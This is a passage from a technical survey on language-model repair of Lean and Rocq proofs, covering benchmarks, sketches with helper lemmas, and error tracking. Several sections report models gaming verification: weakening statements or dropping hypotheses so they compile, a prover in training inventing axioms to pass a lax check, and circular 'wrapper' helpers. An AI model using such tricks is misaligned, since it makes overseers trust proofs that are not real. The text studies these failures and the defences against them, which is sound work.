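*BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) tests how well models repair faulty proof plans. A plan, or blueprint, is a network of formal statements whose links record which other statements each proof uses. Khrulev wrote correct plans for 141 competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark and damaged them in controlled ways to produce 142 failed plans. Some contain a false lemma or a lemma that lacks a necessary hypothesis. Others omit a link, or include a link or statement that the theorem does not need. In 39 plans, the statements and links are all intact, but a simple automatic prover can't prove one of the statements. Twelve plans combine several defects.

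Khrulev accepts a repaired plan only if it meets five conditions:

1. Lean can process the whole file without errors.
2. The target theorem and every statement it depends on have proofs.
3. The target's statement is unchanged, and its proof uses no forbidden shortcut such as `sorry`.
4. No statement in the plan is one that Lean has already refuted.
5. Each proof uses only those lemmas that the plan lists as its dependencies.

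Edit B would fail the second condition, since its weakened claim has a proof but the target does not. The fifth condition is stricter than Lean, which would accept a complete proof that uses an unlisted lemma, even though the plan would then misdescribe the proof. Khrulev allows the opposite mismatch, a listed lemma that the proof no longer uses, and counts it separately. This mismatch could occur when a lemma has become too weak to help.

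The models worked through three interfaces. One offers ten fixed operations on the plan, among them weakening a statement, strengthening its hypotheses, splitting it in two and writing its proof. Another lets the model search for and replace pieces of text, and the third has it rewrite the whole file. The results for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash were:

| Defect | Plans | Fixed operations | Text patches | Full rewrite | Solved by none |
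|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or too strong lemma | 18 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 0 |
| Missing hypothesis | 30 | 21 | 24 | 21 | 6 |
| Missing link | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Unnecessary link | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Unused statement | 14 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Statement too hard for the simple prover | 31 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Awkward formal wording | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Several defects | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
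| Total | 142 | 104 | 109 | 104 | 24 |

The numbers of plans solved with each interface are too close to rank the interfaces, but their costs differ more clearly. Text patches cost 1.30 times as much per solved plan as the fixed operations, and full rewrites cost 2.06 times as much. A second model, Qwen3.6-Flash, solved fewer plans (84, 88 and 84), but the interfaces ranked in the same order by cost.

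Missing hypotheses were harder to repair than false lemmas, even though both defects call for a weaker claim. One likely reason is that a model can often delete a false lemma and prove the theorem another way. To repair a missing hypothesis, the model must identify it and then prove that it holds wherever the proof uses the lemma.

The totals are also limited evidence about weakening, because many successes came from deletion. The model left only the target theorem in the plan in 42 of the 104 successful rewrites, 38 of the 104 successes with fixed operations, and 14 of the 109 with patches. These proofs are valid, but the model dropped the faulty lemma and never had to find its correct form. Khrulev's plans also have at most eight statements, and their defects are artificial. In longer proofs, a lemma may be too important to delete.

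A model using the fixed operations split one of Khrulev's targets, the theorem about 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20, into a base case and an induction step. Lean proved the base case immediately but rejected the model's first two proofs of the step before `omega` succeeded. The split met the definition of a real repair even before the step was proved, because it replaced one hard statement with two easier ones that together suffice to prove it.

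Models using the fixed operations tried to edit the target three times, and the lock on the target blocked each attempt. In 12 responses that rewrote the full file, the returned file no longer contained the target's statement, and the checks rejected all of them.

*Beyond the Library* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, extends this lock to every lemma. It accepts a proof only if the lemma's statement matches the one in the plan byte for byte. The model may add helper lemmas, but it cannot weaken a planned lemma to get a proof accepted. The proving step also cannot correct a false lemma. The plan therefore has to be right in advance, so a separate model checks the informal proof before the system divides it into lemmas.

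### Compiler-only repair of translated statements

The best measurements of how compiler feedback affects the content of statements come from work on translating informal problems into Lean. Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate 300 competition problems into Lean theorem statements, leaving the proofs as `sorry`. If Lean rejected a statement, the model could revise it over several rounds. The researchers compared revision using only Lean's errors with revision that also used a critique of the statement's meaning. They note that with errors alone, a model often gets a statement to compile by deleting or trivializing its hypotheses.

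They ran the experiment once with only the problem text and once with an informal proof as well. A separate language model judged whether each translation was faithful, and a translation passed only if all four of the judge's votes were positive. The table shows percentages of all problems, for the version of the system that translates in four stages:

| Feedback for revision | Compiles (text only) | Compiles and faithful (text only) | Compiles (with proof) | Compiles and faithful (with proof) |
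|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 52.7 |
| Lean errors only | 95.7 | 42.7 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| Lean errors and critique | 94.7 | 50.3 | 96.0 | 77.3 |

With only the problem text, Lean's errors raised the share of statements that compiled by 33.7 percentage points, but the share that were also faithful rose by only 13 points. Adding the critique left compilation about the same and raised the faithful share by another 7.6 points, or about 23 problems. With an informal proof available, errors alone raised compilation by 27 points and the faithful share by 22.3, which left little for the critique to add.

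Weakening does not explain all of the large gap between how many statements compile and how many are faithful. Most of these problems ask for an answer, and without the answer a translator can only state that one exists. The judge tended to reject such statements even when they were accurate. In the full system without informal proofs, this was a reason for 76.8% of the rejections. The effect of the critique is more informative because the same judge scored both versions. But it scored the finished statements, not the edits, so the scores don't show how many revisions removed a hypothesis.

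The full system also instructs the model to put meaning before compilation, treating a faithful statement with a Lean error as useful progress and never keeping one that compiles but has a different meaning. *CAM-Bench* applied a similar rule when translating textbook exercises, rejecting any revision that strengthened an assumption, weakened a conclusion or dropped a quantifier. In proof repair, the equivalent would be to keep the original `key` with its failing tactic rather than accept edit B.

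The translation results are indirect evidence about proof repair. When a translated statement has `sorry` as its proof, nothing after it depends on its content, so a missing hypothesis or conclusion causes no error. Inside a proof, later steps have to reach a fixed goal, which exposes many weakened claims. The translation results make it plausible that models also weaken claims when they repair proofs from error messages alone, but they can't show how often.

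## Introducing helper facts without proof

Weakening a claim usually causes an error later in the proof, where a step needs more than the claim provides. An unproved helper avoids that error because the model can state it as strongly as the failing step requires. The rest of the proof then passes, and only the helper is left unproved.

### How a helper clears an error

Edit C worked this way, with `sorry` as the helper's proof. A model can also attempt a proof of the helper:

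```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have helper : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by
    intro t
    positivity
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := helper x
  linarith
```

The `key` line now passes, and Lean reports the old `positivity` error inside the helper.

A less visible version declares the helper as an axiom above the theorem, with the line `axiom helper : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1`. Lean accepts axioms without proof and gives no warning, although `#print axioms` lists them. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) describes similar tricks that appeared while the company Meituan was training a prover. The original check covered Lean's verdict and the theorem's statement, but not what the model wrote around the theorem. Around training step 80, the pass rate suddenly rose. The researchers then wrote a stricter check that parses the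 whole file and looks for signs of cheating, such as axioms the model has invented. On 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of the cheating model's proofs passed the original check and only 27.9% passed the stricter one. When the researchers resumed training from step 80 with the stricter check, the figures became 68.6% and 48.7%. Invented axioms were only one of several tricks, so these figures don't show how many proofs relied on unproved helpers.

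### Four helpers for one step

Here are four helpers that a model might propose for the `key` line, each a claim about every real t:

| Helper | True? | Gives `key` in one step? | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t² | Yes | Yes, with t = x − 1 | An easy fact |
| 0 ≤ t² − 2t + 1 | Yes | Yes, with t = x | The original claim |
| 0 ≤ t² − 2t | No | Yes, with t = x | Something impossible |
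| 0 ≤ t² + 1 | Yes | No | The original claim and an easy fact |

The helper 0 ≤ t² is the legitimate decomposition from the running example. The next two are the helpers from edits C and D.

The last helper, 0 ≤ t² + 1, is true but irrelevant. If the proof cites it with `linarith [helper x]`, the `key` line still fails, for the same reason as the last line of edit B. An irrelevant helper can't clear the error by itself; the model must also put a placeholder in the failing step or weaken `key`.

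So Lean's verdict singles out the irrelevant helper but treats the other three alike.

### What a compiling sketch proves

Many provers now write files with unproved helper facts on purpose. Such a file, called a proof sketch, contains a complete proof of a theorem from a list of helpers, with placeholders where the helpers' proofs should be. The prover then works on each helper separately.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built from general-purpose language models. The prover tries to prove a goal directly and writes a sketch if that fails. Only the sketch's newly proposed lemmas may contain placeholders, so proving every lemma finishes the theorem. LEAP stores its goals and sketches in a graph, where a goal needs one successful sketch and a sketch needs all of its lemmas proved. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses sketches of the same form. It keeps a sketch if the theorem's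 statement is unchanged and Lean finds no problems other than the missing proofs.

If the helpers are H₁, ..., Hₙ and the theorem is T, then Lean has checked only that T holds if H₁, ..., Hₙ all hold. This implication is true for any T if one helper is false, since everything follows from a false statement, or if one helper is T itself. A model can therefore write a compiling sketch for an unsolved problem or a false theorem. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), whose prover *HILBERT* pairs a general reasoning model with a specialized Lean model, acknowledge that when their sketch compiles, nobody has yet checked that the subgoals are correct or provable.

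One of their examples is a decomposition that succeeds. The problem gives a positive whole number n for which 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, and asks for a proof that n = 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized model with 671 billion parameters, had failed on it in more than 8,000 attempts. The main helpers in Hilbert's sketch are:

- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- 42n divides 41n + 42.
- If 41n + 42 = k · 42n for a natural number k, then k = 1.

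With k = 1 the equation becomes 41n + 42 = 42n, which gives n = 42. On paper, each helper takes a line or two to prove. For the last one, k = 0 is impossible because 41n + 42 is positive, and k ≥ 2 would make the right-hand side at least 84n, which exceeds 41n + 42 for every n ≥ 1.

### When splitting a proof helps

Splitting a theorem into helpers pays off largely because a prover can retry each helper separately. Suppose a prover finishes a theorem in 1% of attempts, and would finish each of three helpers in 20%. With a single attempt at each helper, the chance of proving all three is 0.8%, slightly worse than attempting the theorem. With ten attempts at each, the chance rises to 71%, while thirty attempts at the theorem itself succeed only 26% of the time. But if one of the three helpers is as hard as the theorem, the same thirty attempts give about 8%, and the prover would have done better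 without the sketch. If one is false, the chance is zero. (The calculation treats attempts as independent, which is generous to all of these strategies.)

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares two ways of writing proofs, with a limit of 32 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from an undergraduate mathematics competition, the model solved 10.4% of problems when it wrote whole proofs with feedback from Lean and 28.9% when it worked from sketches. On the easier miniF2F, it solved 90.2% and 93.9% respectively. The comparison counts attempts rather than computing time, so some of the gain may come from extra work per attempt. Still, a prover that banned every `sorry` during its search could not use the sketch method.

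A helper can contain most of the difficulty and still be worth proposing. Kung and colleagues give a sketch for the theorem that, for any sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, ... with c₀ ≠ 0, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + ... + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. The sketch sets K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. One helper is the claim that if the polynomial has at least k distinct real roots, it has exactly k and its degree is k. Another is that in this case k ≤ K, which contradicts the choice of k. Proving k ≤ K is nearly all the remaining work, but the sketch still makes progress because it supplies a suitable k, which the original goal left the prover to find.

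Helpers can also be true and useful but too hard to prove. In a PutnamBench run with one attempt per problem, Hilbert failed on 290 problems when Gemini 2.5 Pro was its reasoning model. On 130 of these, its last step before failing was trying to prove a helper it had already generated. When the weaker gpt-oss-120b did the reasoning, only 6 of 571 failures came at that stage, and 497 came while the system was trying to write a sketch. This is probably because the stronger model could write acceptable sketches for problems whose helpers it could not prove.

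### Circular helpers

A helper fact that is as hard to prove as the theorem is often the theorem restated in other notation. Kung and colleagues found a clear case of this when they ran their system without the language model that reviews each proposed decomposition. The reviewer judges whether the new lemmas are relevant to the goal, make the problem easier and offer a plausible route to a proof. If it rejects a sketch, the system backtracks and tries another.

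They tested the system without the reviewer on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. One goal was to show that two families of permutations, A and B, have the same number of members. The system unfolded the definitions of A and B, which turned the goal into a longer statement about the same objects, and recorded it as an intermediate lemma. To prove the lemma, it folded the definitions back up and proposed a new helper stating that A and B have the same number of members. Lean accepted each step. Except for its name, the new helper was identical to the goal two levels above it.

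LEAP checks that no goal in its graph depends on itself, but this didn't stop the loop because the system treated the copy as a new lemma and repeated the same decomposition until the budget ran out. Comparing each new statement with the goals above it would have caught this copy. That comparison could still miss a reworded copy, or edit C's helper, which replaces a fixed x with "for all t".

LEAP solved A5 within two attempts with the reviewer and failed all eight attempts without it. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from a single problem. If the full system solves A5 half the time, it would fail eight times in a row only about 0.4% of the time. But one success in two attempts is also compatible with a success rate of one in five, which would produce eight straight failures 17% of the time. The recorded loop is better evidence than the count because it shows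 how the budget was lost.

Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a system from the company ByteDance, guard against a circular pattern that is harder to see. Their system has a separate model for writing sketches, and during its training a language model judges every sketch. One pattern that the judge must reject looks like this in outline:

```lean
lemma part : P := by sorry
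lemma wrapper (h : P) : T := by sorry
theorem target : T := wrapper part
```

`part` may be a sensible lemma, but `wrapper` has the same conclusion as the theorem, and its `sorry` leaves the whole argument from P to T unproved. According to the judge's instructions, a few extra `have` lines can disguise this pattern, but one-line proofs are acceptable when their logic is visible, such as a proof of "P and Q" that joins a proof of P to a proof of Q.

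A wrapper isn't always as hard to prove as the theorem. If P is 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 and T is the theorem in the running example, one `linarith` proves the wrapper. If P is 0 ≤ x², the wrapper still needs the missing square. *Seed-Prover 1.5* rejects both on the grounds that the hidden step makes the plan impossible to evaluate. This is reasonable for training a sketch writer, because the model can always write the step out, but rejecting a single repair for this reason would sometimes be wrong.

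Hilbert has less protection against subgoals that restate the theorem. When writing sketches, the model is told not to use subgoals that copy a hypothesis or are more complex than the original problem, and to aim for subgoals that one to three basic tactics can prove. The later check tests only whether each subgoal is correct and provable, so a true restatement of the theorem would pass. A limit of five levels of decomposition prevents an endless loop.

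### Trivial and unused helpers

The judge in *Seed-Prover 1.5* also rejects a sketch if any of its lemmas is trivial, which means it is a tautology, applies a hypothesis directly or follows by mechanical rewriting. A lemma that isolates an important fact is not trivial, even if it has a short proof from the library. By that standard, 0 ≤ t² in the running example should not count as trivial, because the rest of the proof depends on it, although a judge could reasonably disagree.

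Trivial helpers do little harm in a search. Hilbert's sketch for the n = 42 problem contained a fourth helper, which concludes k = 1 from two hypotheses, the equation for k and the statement that every k satisfying it is 1. Its proof just applies the second hypothesis to the first. The sketch still led to a complete proof, with one easy extra lemma to prove.

Trivial helper lemmas matter more when a system rewards sketches. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives a sketch a reward of +1 if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and receives a quality score of at least 0.7, and −1 otherwise. The three-lemma minimum encourages padding, but the veto on trivial lemmas removes the easiest way to pad.

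Unused helpers are a related problem, and systems differ in how they treat them. The judge in *Seed-Prover 1.5* scores a sketch out of ten and multiplies the score by the fraction of valid lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch that would earn 9 but uses only three of its four lemmas drops to 6.8. If the required score of 0.7 corresponds to 7 out of 10, as seems likely, that one unused lemma changes the reward from +1 to −1.

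While planning, LEAP may propose lemmas that the current proof doesn't need and store them in case a later goal does. When Kung and colleagues stopped the system from sharing lemmas between branches of its search, it solved 22 instead of 25 of the 30 easier problems in their olympiad-style benchmark, and 12 instead of 17 of the 30 harder ones. They attribute part of the difference to lemmas proposed ahead of need, but the experiment removed all sharing at once, so it can't show how large that part was. Khrulev's BlueprintRepair also allows a listed lemma that the proof doesn't use.

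In a finished Lean file, a theorem doesn't depend on an unused helper that is a separate lemma with a `sorry`. But if the helper is a `have` inside the theorem's proof, its `sorry` becomes part of the proof that Lean builds, so the theorem depends on `sorryAx` even though no later line cites the helper. Deleting the `have` completely fixes this.

### Refuting a false helper

False helpers are the worst kind to leave in place, because no amount of effort will prove them. They are also the only kind that a model can rule out conclusively. The simplest test is to try small values, as with t = 1 for edit D's helper.

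Testing small values misses some false claims. The claim 0 ≤ t² − 3t + 2 holds for every integer t, since the right-hand side is (t − 1)(t − 2) and no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. It is false for real t, since t = 1.5 gives −0.25, but testing only whole numbers will never show this. Other claims fail only at larger numbers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41². Some claims can't be tested on any list of numbers. One example, from the instructions for *Seed-Prover 1.5*, is the false claim that a bounded increasing sequence must eventually be constant. A counterexample to it is a whole sequence, such as 1 − 1/n.

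A more general method is to ask a prover for a proof of the negation. For edit D's helper this takes three lines:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 - 2 * t := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1
  norm_num at h1
```

The proof assumes the helper, applies it to t = 1 and uses `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, to derive a contradiction. Lean checks the refutation like any other proof, so an accepted refutation shows that the helper is false. The same method works for the sequence claim, provided the prover can construct the sequence and prove the required properties.

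To refute a helper fact, a prover has to put the quantifier inside the negation. Edit D also contains the line `h : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x`, which is about one fixed x. A prover can't show that this is false for an arbitrary x, because it is true at x = 3. The prover must first restate the line as a claim about all x, under any hypotheses the proof has at that point, and then refute that claim. The hypotheses also matter in a proof by contradiction, where they contradict each other, so a helper that looks absurd on its own can legitimately follow from them.

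If a prover fails to refute a helper, that is only weak evidence that the helper is true, and no evidence that it is easy to prove. Edit C's helper passes every refutation test because it is true.

When *Seed-Prover 1.5* works on a theorem, its Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each open lemma. If it disproves one, the system revises the sketch. If it can do neither within its budget, the system splits the lemma into smaller ones. During training, a language model that reasons in ordinary mathematical prose checks the lemmas instead, because the researchers found this more efficient than disproving them in Lean. The model must judge each lemma without relying on the others in the sketch, which may be false, and must account for Lean's conventions for undefined expressions. For instance, Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent infinite sum, so a helper stating that 1 ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 + ...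 means 1 ≤ 0 in Lean.

Such a judge can assess statements when neither a numerical test nor a Lean refutation is practical. But it can also reject a true lemma or pass a false one, which a refutation checked by Lean cannot do. Hilbert limits the risk of rejecting a true lemma by trying to prove each subgoal before judging it. Its specialized prover makes four attempts, and only unproved subgoals go to the reasoning model. This order also saves money, since the prover is cheaper and a valid proof makes the judgment unnecessary.

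If the reasoning model finds a flaw, Hilbert revises the sketch using the model's explanation. Varambally and colleagues list missing hypotheses and natural-number truncation among the common flaws. A hypothesis can go missing when the system turns a `have` into a separate theorem, which no longer has access to the facts around it. In the earlier proof about n − 5 = k, the claim 5 ≤ n followed from 11 ≤ 2n. Without that hypothesis, the separate theorem would be that every natural number is at least 5, which is false for n = 0. The helper was correct in its original context, so the repair is to restore the hypothesis.

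## How a failure moves to another place in the proof

Lean marks the line where a check failed. The mistake that caused the failure may be many lines earlier, and the file may contain further errors that Lean never reached. When an edit clears one error and another appears elsewhere, the edit may or may not have brought the proof closer to completion.

### What Lean does after an error

Lean runs the tactics in a proof from top to bottom, and each tactic starts from the proof state the previous one left. The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* compares a failing tactic to an exception, which travels outward until surrounding code handles it. When a tactic fails, Lean skips the rest of the block, so it doesn't report any errors there.

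When a tactic fails inside a `by` block, the function that runs the block catches the failure by default and reports it, according to Lean's documentation. Lean then closes the unproved goal with a `sorry` of its own and continues after the block. So Lean still checks the last line of the running example after `positivity` fails on the `key` line.

Some tactics recover in the same way. `case`, which works on one named goal, closes that goal with `sorry` if the tactics inside it fail. A bullet (`·`), which marks off the proof of a single goal, does the same. The documentation of Lean's tactic framework describes a setting, `recover`, that controls this behavior. Lean can turn it off for tactics such as `first`, which tries several alternatives and keeps the first that succeeds. With recovery on, `first` could accept an alternative that failed.

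Lean also recovers inside a single expression. If it can't elaborate some part, it logs an error and replaces that part with a "synthetic" `sorry`. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* notes that these placeholders tend to suppress further errors, so the user doesn't get a string of messages about one mistake. Correcting the expression can then reveal errors that Lean had suppressed.

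Recovery can also produce a misleading error. *have tactic error recovery* (van Doorn, 2024) compares two versions of a short proof with the same mistake in a `have`. When the faulty term was inside a `by` block, Lean reported only that mistake. Without the `by` block, Lean also reported that the next line had no goals to solve, although nothing was wrong with that line. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, proposed a fix the same day, so this behavior depends on the version of Lean.

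### Error counts before and after an edit

Edit B still leaves one error, but moves it from the `key` line to the last line. The original is closer to completion because its last line passes, which shows that `key` is enough to prove the theorem and that only a proof of `key` is missing.

A real repair can even raise the count. Here a model tries to prove three inequalities at once:

```lean
theorem three (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 ∧
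    0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 4 * x + 4 ∧ 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 9 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  positivity
  · positivity
  · positivity
```

The `refine` line splits the theorem into its three parts. `positivity` then fails on 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1, for the same reason as in the running example. This call has no bullet, so its failure ends the whole proof, and Lean reports one error. Now suppose the model replaces the call with the line from edit A:

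```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]
  · positivity
  · positivity
```

The first inequality now has a proof, and Lean reaches the other two. Both calls to `positivity` fail, and Lean reports them separately because each has its own bullet. The number of errors has risen from one to two, even though the number of unproved inequalities has fallen from three to two.

If the model had put a bullet before the first `positivity` as well, Lean would have reported three errors at the start, and the same repair would have reduced them to two. The bullet adds no mathematics, but it determines whether the repair raises or lowers the error count.

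Rocq gives less information. It stops at the first error, so an ordinary check reports at most one (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *RAIN*). In a Rocq version of the running example, the check would end at `key`, and the model would get no confirmation that the last line works. The position of the error is still useful, because Rocq has accepted everything above it. If an edit makes an error appear higher in the file, the edit must have caused it, but an error that appears lower may have been there all along.

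### Early mistakes that surface late

A wrong choice can pass every check until the last line. Suppose a model has to find an even number greater than 3 and picks 5:

```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, 3 < n ∧ Even n := by
  refine ⟨5, ?_, ?_⟩
  · norm_num
  · decide
```

Lean accepts the choice of 5 and the proof that 3 < 5. The error appears at `decide`, a tactic that evaluates a statement to see whether it is true. No other tactic on that line will help, because 5 is odd. The model has to go back two lines and choose another number, such as 4.

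The same thing happened on a larger scale in the compiler proof that Paraskevopoulou supervised. The last two placeholders in the main part of the proof relied on the false assumption that two variables holding results could never be the same variable. They can be, so the proof needed a separate case for this. The model had introduced the assumption while laying out the argument, but it caused a problem only when the model tried to fill those placeholders. The model then identified the problem and fixed the proof.

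### Four patterns of movement

**Unmasking an existing error.** The new error was already in the text, but an earlier failure kept Lean from reporting it. The two errors that appear in the three-inequality proof are of this kind. Replacing the failing step with `sorry` in the version before the edit can confirm this. If the "new" error appears there too, the edit did not cause it. This check is automatic for a `have` with its own `by` block, because Lean has already admitted the claim. The check can miss an error if the admitted claim is false, because a later tactic may use the false claim to prove something it shouldn't.

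**Creating a new error.** Suppose the last line of the running example had been `linarith [key]`, and the model had supplied the square but renamed the claim from `key` to `hsq`. Lean would then report `key` as an unknown identifier on the last line. Edit B also leaves one error there, but here the proof needs only a corrected name. Two results are evidence that the edit created this error: the later step passed when Lean admitted the old claim, and it passes again after a correction that adds no new mathematics.

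Changes in the number of goals also create errors. If a tactic starts to produce an extra goal, the tactics after it may run on the wrong goals. The Lean Language Reference recommends bullets partly because they keep the effects of such a change local. Lean also prevents a proof from using names that a tactic generated automatically. The user must name a hypothesis explicitly, so an inserted step can't silently turn one automatic name into another.

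Edit B carries the same missing argument to a new line. The last line passed in the original, so its error is new, and correcting a name won't fix it. Supplying the fact that was missing before, with `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]` on the last line, completes the proof. If the same fact would have closed the old goal and also closes the new one, the edit only moved the gap.

The error message can change even when the gap in the proof does not move. The tactic `try` runs another tactic and succeeds whether or not that tactic does. If the model writes `by try positivity` on the `key` line, the `positivity` error disappears, but Lean then reports the goal on which `positivity` failed, 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1, as unsolved.

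If an edit moves the gap into a placeholder, there is no error to compare. Axiom Math has a tool that turns each placeholder, and each unsolved goal at an error, into a separate lemma. Running it before and after the edit gives two lists of lemmas still to prove, which are easier to compare than two sets of messages.

Repairs can cycle between two errors. In the earlier theorem about n − 5 = k, for example, Lean reports a type mismatch when the claim is written as `(n : ℤ) - 5 = k`. Moving the cast outside the subtraction clears the mismatch but makes `linarith` fail. Moving the cast back inside then seems like the obvious fix, but it brings back the mismatch. Each edit is a sensible response to the latest error message, but neither supplies the missing inequality 5 ≤ n.

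To detect a failure that moves around a proof, a repair system needs a record of several past versions. Comparing each version only with the previous one isn't enough, because the error changes every time. The system has to check whether an earlier combination of goal and error message has returned after a different error.

### Repair cycles in the compiler proof

Paraskevopoulou's report contains several such episodes. The model's first task was to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines. It made some progress but then kept repeating similar failed attempts, so she had it start again from scratch.

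The clearest episode came later, in a file containing the proof that the compiler's executable code matches a more abstract description of the same transformation. This part was conceptually the simplest of the project's four and the closest to the human-written template. The model copied the template's whole proof and then tried to remove the type errors one at a time, over many slow rounds. In the end, Paraskevopoulou changed two tactic calls in the last ten lines by hand. This made Rocq settle the value of a variable that had been blocking the remaining goals.

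Rocq stops at the first error, which probably made this worse. A copied proof can contain dozens of mismatches, and each compilation shows only one. Fixing them in order is reasonable if they are independent, but if they share a cause, the model may correct many symptoms before it reaches a line where the cause is visible. Enough of them may never appear together to suggest a common cause.

She describes the repair process in general as slow and "often circular", with one fix introducing another error. Hypothesis names, which changed as the proof grew, often caused trouble, and goal numbering occasionally did. These are created errors in the sense above, and they are weak evidence of how difficult the mathematics is. The report does not count the cycles, and some errors that seemed to come from a fix may already have been in the file, which is hard to determine when each compilation shows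 only one error.

### Collecting several errors and their goals

RAIN, a system in which a language model writes and repairs Rocq proofs, addresses both gaps in Rocq's feedback. After a failed check, it finds the command that failed, inserts a query for the current goals and hypotheses just before it in a temporary copy, and runs Rocq again. An error message such as "Found no subterm matching ..." alone doesn't show whether the model used the wrong hypothesis, rewrote in the wrong direction or made a mistake several steps earlier. RAIN runs the same query at placeholders such as `Admitted`.

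To find further errors, RAIN disables the text from the first error to the end of that branch of the proof and admits the branch's goals so that Rocq can continue to the next branch. RAIN repeats this to collect up to two more errors and returns all of them in one report. The model can then fix unrelated mistakes together or, if several branches fail on similar goals, reconsider the step that created the branches.

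Admitting a branch can cause new errors. For example, "No such goal" may appear only because the later text no longer matches the proof state. RAIN discards such messages and stops collecting more, since any that follow may be unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two features on 100 theorems from open-source Rocq projects, with ten attempts at each:

| Version | Theorems proved at least once | Successful attempts |
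|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| Without goals and hypotheses | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Without extra errors | 95.0% | 91.4% |
| Without either | 92.0% | 86.8% |

Collecting extra errors saved money and time but did not raise the full system's success rate. The version without it succeeded slightly more often, by about five attempts in a thousand. That difference is within the noise, since the full system with the same model succeeded in 89.8% of attempts in another experiment in the same paper. On theorems that both versions could prove, the extra errors saved 7.0% of the money and 10.9% of the time. Goals and hypotheses saved 13.0% of the money and 26.8% of the time, and they also appear to have helped the model succeed.

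This fits how masking works. A hidden error adds a round when it appears, but it will appear if the model has enough rounds, whereas a model that has only the error message may never infer the goal at a failed step. But most proofs in the sample were short (89 of the 100 had human-written versions of at most 30 steps), and multi-error reports might matter more in long proofs with many branches.

### Evidence from program verification and systems modelling

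Two studies from outside proof assistants measured how errors change during repair. One of them, *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied Verus, the verifier for Rust programs. Verus attempts no proofs until the program passes its type checks, so correcting a type error can reveal a whole set of failed proof obligations. The repair systems in the study fix type mismatches first for this reason, but Verus imposes no natural order on the remaining repairs.

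The main example is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. At first, Verus verifies five obligations and counts one error, although its messages describe two problems. The running total may overflow, and a loop invariant (a claim that should hold on every pass) may fail. The default rule repairs the overflow first. Five rounds later, Verus still verifies five obligations and counts one error.

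Another path repairs the invariant first and verifies the whole program in five rounds. The order matters because the invariant ties the running total to its mathematical value and, together with a bound on that value, rules out overflow. Along this path, the error count first rose to two, with five obligations verified. The alternative repair at that point gave six verified obligations and three errors. A system that always preferred more verified obligations would have chosen that alternative, which led to a dead end.

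Jiang and colleagues recorded such alternatives in 3,224 repair trees. Each tree starts from one faulty program and branches according to which reported type of error the system repairs next. At 4,943 states, one choice led to a strictly better result than the others. A rule based only on which types of error were present, always choosing the type that was most often best for that combination, was right at 62.0% of these states. Chance must explain some of the remaining 38%, since the researchers sampled each repair only once and another sample could have given a different result.

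A model trained to choose which error to repair next, using the program, the error messages and the repair history, raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194 on 1,270 test trees, gaining 12 and losing 3. Repair order made a small difference. Most trees offered no choice on the default path, and changing the order can't help if the repair model can't supply the argument the proof needs.

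LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, use a simple method to classify persistent errors. A language model wrote descriptions in SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems such as vehicles and medical devices, and a checker returned errors for the model to fix. The researchers call an error persistent if the same message appears in two consecutive versions. If the checker highlights the same text in both versions, they conclude that the model did not address the error. If the highlighted text differs, they conclude that the model tried and failed.

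Of 1,502 errors tracked from one version to the next, 1,262 disappeared and 240 persisted. In 155 of the persistent cases, nearly two thirds, the checker highlighted the same text again, so the model seems to have left the faulty text alone. In the other 85, the checker highlighted different text. These may include a few successful repairs, because a file can contain the same error twice. If the model fixes one copy, the checker still reports the same error but highlights the other copy.

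A proof-repair system could use the same comparison to find rounds in which the model ignored the message, but it would miss relocated errors. Edit B replaces a `positivity` message with a `linarith` message, so the system would count the original error as resolved. It would also count a resolved error at every step of the cycle between the type mismatch and the failed `linarith`, because no message appears twice in a row. To catch either case, the system has to compare the remaining goals and include versions earlier than the previous one.

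## How often a cleared error leads to a finished proof

A model can clear one error after another without finishing the proof. Researchers have to count both cleared errors and proved theorems to learn what repair achieves. Few studies do, and the clearest example comes from a prover that repairs single tactics during its search.

### Repaired tactics and proved theorems

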